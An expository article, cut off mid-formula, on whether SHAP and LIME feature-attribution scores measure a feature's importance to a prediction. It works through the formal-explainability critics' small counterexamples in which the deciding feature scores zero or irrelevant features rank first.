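# Why Shapley-value explanations may not measure a feature's importance to a decision

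## What SHAP, LIME and logic-based explanations compute

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to give people reasons for the outputs of machine-learning models. The most accurate models for tasks such as credit scoring, fraud detection and medical diagnosis are often too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. A common remedy is feature attribution, which gives every input feature a number for its share in one prediction. The best-known feature-attribution software is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which takes its formula from game theory. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is slightly older and fits a simple model that approximates the original near the input being explained. Users commonly read the numbers from both as a measure of how much each feature mattered.

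Researchers in formal explainability, a field that defines explanations in logic and computes them with guarantees for every input considered, dispute that reading. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe "critical flaws" in the definition behind SHAP and warn that it can mislead people who rely on it. To support this, they compute both SHAP scores and logical explanations for the same prediction and check whether the two pick out the same features.

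### Which features mattered here?

Here, a model is a function f that takes the values of n features and returns a class or a number. An instance is one input together with the model's output for it. An explanation of an instance should identify which features of the input mattered to the output.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko begin with a passenger on the Titanic. About 32% of passengers survived, and a simple statistical model gives this one a 67% chance. Being female accounts for the rise, while travelling third class lowers her chance and being an adult lowers it slightly. Attribution is easy here because each feature acts on the output separately. Their 2014 paper, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, gives the linear case, where a feature's contribution is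 its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average value. For example, if f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, then at the input (1/2, 1/3) the first feature contributes 1 and the second −1.

In most models the features interact, so varying them one at a time is a mistake. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the logical expression 1 OR 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so a method that compares the output with and without each single feature would rate both values as irrelevant to the result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko rejected that conclusion and inferred that a sound method has to consider every subset of the features, which game theory already had a rule for doing.

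### The Shapley value

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Shapley value*, traces the rule to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley, who wanted to define what each player in a cooperative game can expect to receive. Such a game has a set N of n players and a characteristic function v, which gives every set S of players a worth v(S). When player i joins S, the worth changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the player's marginal contribution to that set. The Shapley value of player i is a weighted sum of these changes over all sets S that do not contain i:

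φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

If the players enter a room in random order, with all n! orders equally likely, the weight for S is the probability that player i finds exactly the members of S already there. The members of S can arrive before player i in |S|! orders, and the remaining players can arrive afterwards in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so this probability is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. The Shapley value is the average of what player i adds on arrival. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for finding one particular other player, and 1/3 for arriving last.

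The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency requires the players' shares to add up to the worth of the full set. Symmetry gives equal shares to any two players who add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them. Linearity (many authors use the narrower name additivity) makes a player's share in the sum of two games equal to the sum of the shares in each. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any set.

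Létoffé and colleagues write, "Given a characteristic function, the Shapley values are unique." The axioms offer no help in choosing that function, and changing it generally changes the scores. Researchers have used quite different functions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier statistical work in which the worth of a set of variables was the share of variance that a regression on those variables explains. Štrumbelj and Kononenko at first retrained the classifier on each subset of features and took the change in its prediction. Two analysts can therefore accept every axiom, calculate correctly, and still assign different scores to the same feature of the same instance.

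### The game behind a SHAP score

For SHAP the players are the features, and the worth of a set is the output one should expect on learning the instance's values for those features and nothing else:

v(S) = E[ f(x) | x_S = v_S ]

Here E is the expected value, x_S is the features in S, and v_S is the list of values those features have in the instance. This literature also uses v for worth, so v(S) is the worth of the set S. A feature's SHAP score is its exact Shapley value in this game. If all inputs are equally likely, v(S) is the average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S.

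When no features are known, the worth is the model's average output, which may not be zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko subtract this average from every worth, which doesn't change the marginal contributions. Efficiency then means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this instance and its average output.

Computing an expected value also requires numerical outputs. For a classifier, Štrumbelj and Kononenko choose one class and explain either the model's probability for it or a 1 or 0 indicating whether the model predicts it. Létoffé and colleagues also work with classifiers whose class labels are numbers, such as 0, 1, 4 and 7, and average the labels. The scores then depend on which numbers label the classes.

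The smallest useful example is f = x₁ AND x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 and all four inputs are equally likely. The instance to explain is (1, 1), which has output 1.

| Features known to be 1 | Inputs that remain possible | Worth (average output) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 1/4 |
| feature 1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 1/2 |
| feature 2 | (0,1), (1,1) | 1/2 |
| both | (1,1) | 1 |

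If feature 1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. If it comes second, it raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. Its score is the average of the two gains, 3/8. The same calculation gives feature 2 a score of 3/8. The two scores add up to 3/4, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 1/4.

The same calculation fixes the problem in the OR example. The expected output is 3/4 when neither feature is known, and knowing either one raises it to 1. The feature added first therefore contributes 1/4 and the second contributes 0, so each feature's average over the two orders is 1/8.

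### What the authors say a score means

The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper with introducing Shapley values as a measure of a variable's importance to a single prediction. The 2010 paper restates the null-player axiom, under which a feature with "no influence on the prediction" receives 0. It then makes the strong claim that this axiom, together with efficiency and symmetry, ensures that "any effect the features might have" on the output will show up in the contributions.

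Their 2014 paper describes a contribution as a number that represents a feature's influence. A positive contribution raises the prediction for the instance and a negative one lowers it. They write of a feature's contribution in the linear case that "if it is 0, it has no contribution". They also tested the explanations on 122 participants, whose understanding of the model appeared to improve.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended this method to cover several others, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the result SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They restated the Shapley axioms as three properties of explanations. Local accuracy requires the scores and the model's average output to add up to its output for the input being explained. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to have a score of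 zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes in a way that raises the feature's contribution or leaves it the same in every context.

Lundberg and Lee describe the scores in two ways. They write in their abstract that "SHAP assigns each feature an importance value for a particular prediction." In the caption to their main diagram, they describe a SHAP value as "the change in the expected model prediction when conditioning on that feature", averaged over orderings. The caption restates the formula and is hard to dispute. The critics object to the abstract's interpretation of the scores as importance.

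Under the null-player axiom, a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero. The converse doesn't follow, because a feature that adds to one set and subtracts from another can also score zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's assurance that any effect will show up depends on this converse, which the axioms don't guarantee. The critics also judge SHAP by the claim that a zero score means no effect. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, writes that a value of 0 "indicates no contribution", and then looks for models in which this is false.

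### How the SHAP tool estimates the scores

A model with n features has 2ⁿ subsets of features, each with its own worth, so 30 features give more than a billion worths. Marques-Silva notes that computing the exact scores from a function's truth table takes time polynomial in the size of the table. But the table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no feature, so for models of ordinary size the software has to estimate the scores.

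Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2014 procedure estimates the contribution of feature i by sampling. For each sample, it draws a random order of the features and a random data point w. It then builds two hybrid inputs that take the instance's values for the features before i in the order and w's values for those after it. Feature i has the instance's value in the first hybrid and w's value in the second. The procedure runs the model on both and subtracts the second output from the first. The average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the score if the features are independent, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of draws.

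Lundberg and Lee's own general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It takes a number of subsets S and estimates the worth of each: keep the instance's values for the features in S, fill in the others from a sample of data (the background data), run the model and average. It then fits a linear formula with one coefficient per feature to these worths, and the coefficients are the estimated scores. The fit gives each subset the weight

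(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, a subset of one or three features has weight 1/4 and a subset of two has weight 1/8. The empty and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the average output and the instance's output exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression returns the Shapley values. In the AND example the constant must be 1/4 and the coefficients must add up to 3/4. The two single-feature subsets have equal weight and equal worth, so the best fit splits the 3/4 evenly, again 3/8 each.

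For models built from decision trees, a separate algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the proportion of training examples that end in each leaf instead of random filling-in.

The SHAP tool's output can differ from the exact SHAP score if the tool tries too few subsets or the background data represents the inputs badly. Kernel SHAP also fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, but Lundberg and Lee define the score with a conditional expectation. The two can differ when features are correlated. An odd output from the tool is therefore weak evidence against the definition, whereas an odd exact score is stronger evidence because more sampling would not remove it.

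### How LIME samples, weights and fits

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain how a model behaves near a given instance, whatever it does elsewhere. LIME first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, and marks each part as present or absent. It then makes several thousand copies of the input with parts removed at random, and runs the model on each copy. A copy at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), so closer copies count for more, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME picks a small number of parts and uses these weights to fit a linear formula in those parts to the model's outputs.

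LIME's explanation is the list of coefficients. In the LIME paper's illustration, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME shows sneezing and headache as contributing to the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Users treat the features with large coefficients as the important ones, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes the method this way.

For the AND instance, suppose that an absent feature takes the value 0 and that the linear formula has a constant term. If all four inputs have equal weight, both coefficients are 1/2. As the width σ shrinks, both rise towards 1. Like SHAP, LIME scores the two features equally, but the size of its coefficients depends on σ, which the user chooses.

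Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and Kernel SHAP are the same kind of regression with different weights. LIME's weights are chosen heuristically and do not in general yield Shapley values. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the instance, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully.

### Explanations with guarantees

Formal explainability starts from sets of features instead of scores. It needs a rule, called the similarity predicate, for when two outputs count as the same. Two classifier outputs count as the same if they are the same class, and two numerical outputs do if they differ by no more than a tolerance δ.

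An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features which, fixed to the instance's values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. "Minimal" means that removing any feature from the set would destroy the guarantee. An instance can have several minimal sets, and a minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest one. An algorithm can find a minimal set by starting with all n features fixed, which trivially guarantees the prediction, and freeing them one at a time. Each time, an automated reasoner checks whether any input that matches the instance on the features still fixed gets a different prediction. If one does, the algorithm fixes the feature again. Fixing more features can never break a guarantee, so n checks are enough. Each check may be hard for a large model, and Marques-Silva names scalability as the best-known limitation of the approach.

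A contrastive explanation shows why the model did not give some other output. It is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they are allowed to vary while the rest stay fixed.

In the AND example, fixing either feature at 1 does not determine the output, because the other could be 0. Fixing both guarantees a 1, so the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}. Changing either feature to 0 is enough to change the output to 0, so there are two contrastive explanations, {1} and {2}. For OR at (1, 1), {1} and {2} are the abductive explanations and {1, 2} is the only contrastive one.

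The reversal is an instance of a general duality. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, that is, a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every one of them, and each contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones. They must overlap because the prediction cannot change while every feature in an abductive explanation keeps its original value.

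Contrastive explanations also connect this work to adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that make a model change its output. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can be altered to change the output, where every feature in the set is needed. The distance between the original input and the adversarial example is the number of features altered, regardless of how much each one changes.

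A feature is relevant to an instance if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. By the duality, a feature is also relevant exactly when it occurs in at least one contrastive explanation. In the AND example, both features are relevant and both have a SHAP score of 3/8, so the SHAP scores are consistent with the logical definition of relevance.

Relevance, however, is defined for an instance, not for the model as a whole. With the same function f = x₁ AND x₂, the input (0, 1) gives output 0, and x₁ = 0 alone determines that output. The set {1} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, so feature 2 is irrelevant. Yet feature 2 is not a null player in the SHAP game for this instance, because the expected output is 1/4 when no features are known and rises to 1/2 when x₂ = 1 is known. The null-player axiom therefore does not guarantee that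 an irrelevant feature will score zero, and the two approaches can disagree.

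## Small models in which the deciding feature scores zero

For f = x₁ AND x₂ at the input (0, 1), feature 1 alone decides the output. Its SHAP score there is −3/8, and the irrelevant feature 2 scores 1/8. This disagrees only mildly with logic, because the deciding feature still has the larger absolute score and so ranks first. Critics have found models in which the ranking fails too, because the deciding feature scores exactly 0 while the irrelevant features have nonzero scores. These models are small enough to work out by hand, so anything odd in the scores comes from their definition, not from sampling error in the SHAP tool.

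### Two features and four inputs

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a table with two yes-or-no features and a number α that can be anything except zero.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instance is (1, 1), with output 1. The output is 1 exactly when x₁ is 1, whatever the value of x₂. So {1} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, which makes feature 1 relevant and feature 2 irrelevant. When the outputs are real numbers, the tolerance δ has to be small enough that no other output counts as equal to 1. For positive α, the suggested δ is no larger than α.

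With all four inputs equally likely, the worths are as follows.

| Features known to be 1 | Outputs that remain possible | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 − 6α, 1 + 2α, 1, 1 | 1 − α |
| feature 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 1 + 2α, 1 | 1 + α |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Take α to be positive. If feature 1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 1 − α to 1, a gain of α. If it comes second, it lowers the expected output from 1 + α to 1, a loss of α. These average to 0, so feature 1 scores 0. Feature 2 gains 2α if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores α. The scores add up to α, the difference between the output (1) and the average output (1 − α), as efficiency requires.

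With α = 1 the outputs are −5, 3, 1 and 1, which can be read as numbered classes. With α = 1/4 they are −1/2, 3/2, 1 and 1, the version that Létoffé and colleagues use in their 2026 overview as an example of a regression model (a model that predicts a quantity). With α = 1000, feature 2 scores 1000 and feature 1 still scores 0, and feature 2's score can grow without limit. The size of the score is not very informative by itself, because a larger α also stretches the outputs. The gap between the lowest and the highest output is 8α, and feature 2 always scores an eighth of it. At every scale, feature 2 gets the whole difference between the output and the average, so feature 1 gets none of it.

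The numbers in the table look contrived, and a more general version shows how much freedom there is in choosing them. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, had earlier worked out the scores for any table of this shape. Let the output be a at (0, 0), b at (0, 1), and c at both inputs where x₁ is 1. At the instance (1, 1) the scores are

feature 1: c/2 − 3b/8 − a/8

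feature 2: (b − a)/8

Feature 1 scores zero exactly when c = (3b + a)/4, where a and b can be any two different numbers. The paper's example has a = 0, b = 4 and c = 3, which gives feature 2 a score of 1/2. The output b counts three times as much as a because its input, (0, 1), shares the value x₂ = 1 with the instance, so b enters the average both when no feature is known and when only feature 2 is known.

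The equation also requires the output c to lie strictly between a and b, so the model needs at least three different outputs. A two-feature table of this shape with only 0s and 1s therefore cannot give its deciding feature a score of zero. Larger yes-or-no functions can give a relevant feature a score of zero, but that requires a separate proof.

### A college and its honors students

In the critics' best-known example, a small college wants to predict how many extra-curricular activities, from 0 to 7, each student will take up. It knows three features of each student: whether she is an honors student, whether she comes from an urban household, and whether her field is humanities, arts or sciences. Marques-Silva (2024) presents two decision trees for this task side by side in the lecture slides *Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

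| Student | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| honors, any household, any field | 1 | 1 |
| not honors, humanities or sciences | 0 | 0 |
| not honors, arts, non-urban household | 4 | 2 |
| not honors, arts, urban household | 7 | 3 |

The instance is an honors student from an urban household who studies sciences, and both trees predict one activity for her. In both trees honors status alone guarantees this prediction, so it would stay the same if she moved to the country or switched to the arts. A student without honors never gets it. Honors status is therefore the only relevant feature, and the smallest adversarial example changes only that feature.

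There are twelve kinds of student, and the calculation treats them as equally likely. The value of a set of features is the average prediction for the students who match the student being explained on those features.

| What is known about her | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 17/12 | 11/12 |
| urban household | 5/3 | 1 |
| sciences | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| urban household and sciences | 1/2 | 1/2 |
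| honors, alone or with anything else | 1 | 1 |

(In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues print 10/12 for the worth of "urban household" in the first tree. The six matching predictions add up to 10, so the entry should read 10/6, or 5/3, and the rest of their working uses that value.)

With the weights for three players, the score of honors status in the first tree is

1/3 × (1 − 17/12) + 1/6 × (1 − 5/3) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2)

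= −5/36 − 4/36 + 3/36 + 6/36 = 0

The urban household changes the expected prediction only when it is added first, so its score is 1/3 × (5/3 − 17/12) = 1/12. The field of study changes it when added first or directly after the household, so its score is 1/3 × (1/2 − 17/12) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 5/3) = −1/2. The same steps give the scores for the second tree.

| Feature | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
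| honors status | 0 | 5/18 (0.278) |
| urban household | 1/12 (0.083) | 1/36 (0.028) |
| field of study | −1/2 | −2/9 (−0.222) |

Someone who reads the first tree's scores as importance would tell this student that her field of study lowered the prediction, her household raised it slightly, and her honors status had no effect. By absolute size, the first tree's scores rank field first, then household, then honors. The second tree's scores rank the deciding feature, honors, first, followed by field and household, but these two irrelevant features still have non-zero scores. The two trees differ only in their predictions for arts students without honors. This student is not one of them, and the trees treat every honors student identically.

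It is worth asking how finely the critics had to tune these numbers. Suppose the tree predicts p activities for non-urban arts students without honors and q for urban ones, and leave everything else as it is. The scores are then

honors status: (18 − p − 2q)/36

urban household: (q − p)/36

field of study: −(p + 2q)/36

Honors status scores zero only if p + 2q = 18. If p and q are whole numbers from 0 to 7, this happens only for p = 4, q = 7 and for p = q = 6. In the second case the household also scores zero, so only the first pair produces a complete reversal, in which the only relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. A wrong ranking is much more common, because the field of study outranks honors status whenever p + 2q is greater than 9, which holds for 33 of the 49 pairs that don't include the number 1.

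Other examples by Huang and Marques-Silva also rank the features wrongly, though they were not tuned to make a score exactly zero. One classifier with three yes-or-no features outputs 1 if x₁ = 1, and otherwise outputs the highest number among the features that are switched on, or 0 if none is. At the input (1, 0, 0), only feature 1 is relevant, but its score is the smallest in absolute value: −1/24, compared with −1/6 for feature 2 and −7/24 for feature 3. Another classifier has a yes-or-no feature x₁ and two other features with three values each. It outputs 1 if x₁ = 1, 2 if x₁ = 0 and both other features equal 2, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 2, 2), the deciding feature x₁ scores about 0.019 and each of the irrelevant ones about 0.185, roughly ten times as much.

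### How the contributions cancel

In the first college tree, learning that the student is an honors student always sets the expected prediction to 1. This can raise or lower the expectation, depending on what was already known. If only her urban household is known, the expected prediction is 5/3, because urban arts students without honors might take up seven activities, so learning that she is an honors student lowers it. If only her field is known, the expected prediction is 1/2, so learning the same fact raises it. Honors status changes the expectation in all four cases, by between 5/12 and 2/3 of an activity. The Shapley value averages these changes with their signs, and here the increases and decreases cancel to zero.

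The critics name two causes. The score is computed over every subset of fixed features, including those that leave the deciding feature free, and it uses the numerical values of the classes. Because of the first cause, predictions for arts students without honors affect the explanation for a science student with honors. But this can't be the whole problem, since every Shapley value, including the critics' own repaired scores, is computed over all the subsets. Abductive explanations also depend on distant inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) note in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that both approaches start from one instance and use the function's behavior across all points.

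They differ in the information they use from those points. A test for an abductive explanation checks only whether an output is the same as the instance's, so 4, 7, 2 and 3 all count as different from 1. The SHAP game adds the outputs up, so replacing the 4 and the 7 for two distant groups of students with 2 and 3 moves honors status from last place to first.

A related diagnosis draws on the study of voting, where a member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without that member. Shapley and Shubik (1954) measured a voter's power by the chance of being critical. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to explanations by counting a set of features as winning if fixing them guarantees the prediction. The paper argues that SHAP scores overlook whether a feature is critical, because the scores measure contributions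 to an expected value. In the two-feature table, feature 1 is critical in either order, because the prediction is guaranteed only once feature 1 is fixed. Feature 2 is never critical, so a Shapley value for the game of winning and losing sets would give feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0.

The second cause, the use of class values, matters most when the classes are only names. Suppose the three outputs of the two-feature table with α = 1 stand for three kinds of loan. The features' scores then depend on how the classes are numbered, even though the model stays the same. If the class at (0, 0) is numbered 0, the instance's class 1 and the class at (0, 1) 2, feature 1 scores −1/4 and feature 2 scores 1/4. Swapping the numbers 0 and 2 reverses both signs. If the instance's class counts as 1 and every other class as 0, feature 1 scores 1/2 and feature 2 scores 0, which agrees with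 the logical analysis.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko themselves used the last of these codings for classifiers, and it removes the counterexample. When classes are only names, the zero therefore depends on an optional numbering. Létoffé and colleagues concede that the earlier classifiers could look somewhat artificial for this reason. The objection doesn't apply to regression models, because their outputs are real quantities that are normally averaged. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) answers the objection with a simple regression tree whose scores are similarly unsatisfactory. The college example is in between. It is presented as a classifier, but a number of activities is a quantity that a college might well want to average.

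The zero also depends on how likely the inputs are, and the critics assume throughout that all inputs are equally likely. Suppose that in the two-feature table x₂ is 1 three times out of four, independently of x₁, which is still 1 half the time. The average output is then 1 instead of 1 − α. Feature 1 adds nothing when it comes first and subtracts α when it comes second, so it scores −α/2, and feature 2 scores α/2. The deciding feature's score is no longer zero, but it still doesn't outrank the irrelevant one. With these probabilities, the deciding feature would score zero in a different table, one where the output c equals (7b + a)/8. Changing the distribution can therefore remove the zero from a particular model, but it doesn't prevent SHAP from giving a deciding feature zero in other models.

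### Why the axioms do not prevent it

As in the AND example at (0, 1), feature 2 of the two-feature table is irrelevant but not a null player, so the null-player axiom does not require its score to be zero. Adding it to the empty set changes the value by 2α, because x₁ could still be 0, and the output would then be 1 − 6α or 1 + 2α depending on x₂.

Nor does the axiom protect feature 1, which reaches zero by adding α to one set and taking α from another. The remaining axioms are no help either:

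- Symmetry does not apply, because the two features add different amounts to the empty set (α and 2α).
- Efficiency requires the scores to add up to α, and 0 + α does so.
- Linearity explains why feature 2's score grows with α. Doubling α doubles every departure of the output from 1, which amounts to adding the same game to itself, so each feature's score doubles too.

Lundberg and Lee's consistency property also holds. Between the first college tree and the second, the contribution of honors status rises from −5/12 to 1/12 when nothing is known and from −2/3 to 0 when only the household is known. It stays at 1/2 in the other two cases. Under consistency, the score of honors status should therefore not fall, and it rises from 0 to 5/18.

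Only one rule satisfies all the axioms. When the worth of a set is defined as the expected output, that rule gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of α. Anyone who finds these scores unacceptable has to give up an axiom, define the worth of a set differently, or stop reading the scores as importance.

### What one counterexample can settle

Huang and Marques-Silva remark that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a theory, in this case Štrumbelj and Kononenko's assurance that any effect of a feature will show up in its contribution. Marques-Silva quotes this assurance in his slides, then asks whether a relevant feature can score zero and whether an irrelevant one can have a nonzero score. In the small models, both happen, but the two results are not equally important.

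It is hard to dispute that a relevant feature can score zero, and the point hardly depends on formal explainability. In the first college tree, if the student loses honors status and nothing else changes, the prediction drops from 1 to 0. In the two-feature table, the same kind of change moves the output by 2α, which can be arbitrarily large. These are effects in the ordinary sense, yet the feature's contribution is zero in both cases. A SHAP score of zero, even an exact one, is therefore not enough on its own to infer that a feature had no effect on a prediction.

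The objection to giving an irrelevant feature a non-zero score also depends on the premise that a feature outside every abductive explanation has no importance. A defender of SHAP can reply that the household and the field of study affect what one should expect before learning about honors, and that the score measures this effect on expectations. Both sides accept the numbers, so the calculation can't settle the disagreement.

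A few hand-built tables can't show how often a deciding feature scores zero. That takes exhaustive counts and tests on trained models. The critics chose the outputs to produce the failure, and Létoffé and colleagues themselves say the early examples may have come from a small number of possible cases. However, the tables do rule out a guarantee that covers all models. Someone who wants to rely on the ranking for a particular model needs another reason to think that the contributions of its important features don't cancel, and neither the axioms nor a more accurate estimate of the scores can provide one.

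## Proofs for larger Boolean functions and for continuous models

SHAP scores can go wrong in models much larger than a two-feature table with hand-picked outputs. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct bad cases for Boolean functions (functions whose features and output are all 0 or 1) with arbitrarily many variables. Their earlier work had found such cases by searching through functions of at most four variables, which left open the possibility that they disappear as the number of features grows. Létoffé and colleagues later added models with real-valued features and outputs. Huang and Marques-Silva disclose that the NeurIPS conference rejected the 2023 paper, but its constructions are simple enough to check by hand.

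### An irrelevant feature that ranks first

One construction starts from a function of m features that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 0, and 0 otherwise. It then adds another feature as a switch. The new function equals the original when the switch is 1, and is 0 otherwise. In the instance being explained, every feature is 1, so the output is 0.

When m = 3, feature 4 is the switch. Setting any one of features 1, 2 and 3 to 0 changes the output to 1. Setting the switch to 0 leaves the output at 0, whatever values the other features have. The only abductive explanation is {1, 2, 3}, so the switch is irrelevant.

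The worth of a set depends only on how many of the first three features it contains and on whether it contains the switch.

| Number of features 1–3 in the set | Worth without the switch | Worth with the switch | What the switch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning that the switch is on rules out the half of the inputs where the output has to be 0, so the expected output doubles. In a random order the switch is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last, so its score is the average of the last column, 11/64, or about 0.17.

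The effect of adding feature 1 depends on which features have already been added. If neither feature 2 nor feature 3 has been added, feature 1 raises the expected output, by 1/16 without the switch and 1/8 with it. If one of them has, it changes nothing. If both have, it lowers the expected output to 0, from 1/4 without the switch and from 1/2 with it. The weighted average is −23/192, about −0.12, and by symmetry features 2 and 3 have the same value. The switch therefore ranks above all three, although each of them can change the output on its own and the switch cannot.

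Adding features widens the gap. With n features, the irrelevant switch scores (1/n) × (1 − (n + 1)/2ⁿ), and the other features share the rest of the total fixed by the efficiency property. With ten features, the switch scores about 0.099 and each of the others about −0.012, so the switch's score is about eight times as large in absolute value. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the switch ranks first for every n ≥ 4.

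The switch belongs to no contrastive explanation, so Huang and Marques-Silva warn against taking its positive score as a sign that it could help turn the 0 into a 1. The defender's reply from the college example applies here too, since the switch does affect what one should expect.

### Recipes for the other failures

A more flexible construction also produces irrelevant features with non-zero scores. It starts with two different Boolean functions, g and h, where h outputs 1 whenever g does. The combined function equals g when a new feature is 0 and h when it is 1. In the instance being explained, the new feature is 1 and the remaining features have values where both g and h output 0. Fixing any set of features that guarantees a 0 from h also guarantees a 0 from g, so no abductive explanation includes the new feature. Yet its score is positive, because h outputs 1 more often than g, so fixing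 the new feature at 1 never lowers the expected output and sometimes raises it.

A symmetric construction can give a relevant feature a Shapley score of exactly zero. It uses two copies of one function on separate features, plus a selector feature that chooses which copy decides the output. Both copies receive the same input values and output 1. Swapping the copies turns each set of known features into a matching set, and the selector's contributions to the two sets cancel. The smallest case outputs x₁ if x₃ = 0 and x₂ if x₃ = 1. At (1, 1, 1), the scores of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. The selector x₃ is relevant because x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 together guarantee the output.

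Combining the two recipes gives functions with both failures for every even number of features, starting at four. Létoffé and colleagues add that swapping the output's 0s and 1s reverses the sign of every score without changing its size. Each failure therefore occurs for predictions of both 0 and 1.

The zeros are weaker evidence here than in the college example. Changing x₃ alone at (1, 1, 1) leaves the output at 1, so the selector matters only in combination with another feature. No Boolean function can give a score of zero to a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself. If such a feature guarantees a 1, every set that contains it has worth 1. Adding it to a set can't lower the worth, and adding it to the empty set raises it, so its score is positive. By the same argument, a feature that guarantees a 0 has a negative score. The complete reversal therefore needs at least three different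 outputs.

The proofs also do not establish that failures are common. Huang and Marques-Silva give lower bounds, which they call "fairly loose", on the number of affected functions. The bound for irrelevant features with non-zero scores is close to 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹, out of 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions of n features. For four features this is roughly 250 functions out of 65,536, or 0.4%, and the guaranteed share shrinks quickly as n grows. For the case where an irrelevant feature ranks first, they construct one function for each n. The true shares may be far higher in both cases.

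### A model with real-valued outputs

The two-feature table from the previous section already had a regression version, with the outputs −1/2, 1 and 3/2. Létoffé and colleagues concede that a regression model with three possible outputs still looks artificial. They therefore spread the same pattern over a square. In the notation of their 2026 overview, the model is π₃, and both features range from −1/2 to 3/2:

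- π₃ = x₁ if x₁ is at least 1/2
- π₃ = x₂ − 2 if both features are below 1/2
- π₃ = x₂ + 1 if x₁ is below 1/2 and x₂ is at least 1/2

The instance is (1, 1), with output 1. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂. For a small enough tolerance, {1} is therefore the only abductive explanation, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

If all points of the square are equally likely, the output averages 1 over the right half, −2 over the lower left quarter and 2 over the upper left quarter, so the worth of the empty set is 1/2. Knowing x₁ = 1 gives a worth of 1. When x₂ = 1, the output averages 1 on the right and equals 2 on the left, so knowing x₂ = 1 gives a worth of 3/2. The full set has worth 1. These worths match the two-feature table with α = 1/2, so feature 1 again scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/2.

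Létoffé and colleagues calculate the scores at this one instance, but the same steps work for any input where both features are at least 1/2. There, feature 1 scores x₁ − 3/4 − x₂/4 and feature 2 scores (1 + x₂)/4. Much as with the college's decision tree, the exact zero is rarer than the wrong ranking. Feature 1's score is exactly zero only along a line, but feature 2 outranks feature 1 whenever x₁ lies strictly between 1/2 and 1 + x₂/2, which covers 15/16 of that quarter of the square. In the lower right quarter, the ranking is correct apart from ties on the edge.

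### Continuous and smooth models

The output of π₃ jumps at x₁ = 1/2, and many of the models people use in practice have no jumps. Létoffé and colleagues respond with a continuous family, π₄, in which both features range from 0 to 2 and the instance is again (1, 1). A number α, which can be anything except zero, sets the size of the effect. For positive α, their four-part formula simplifies to two lines:

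- π₄ = x₁ + 4α(x₁ − 1) × min(1, 2 − x₂) if x₁ ≥ 1
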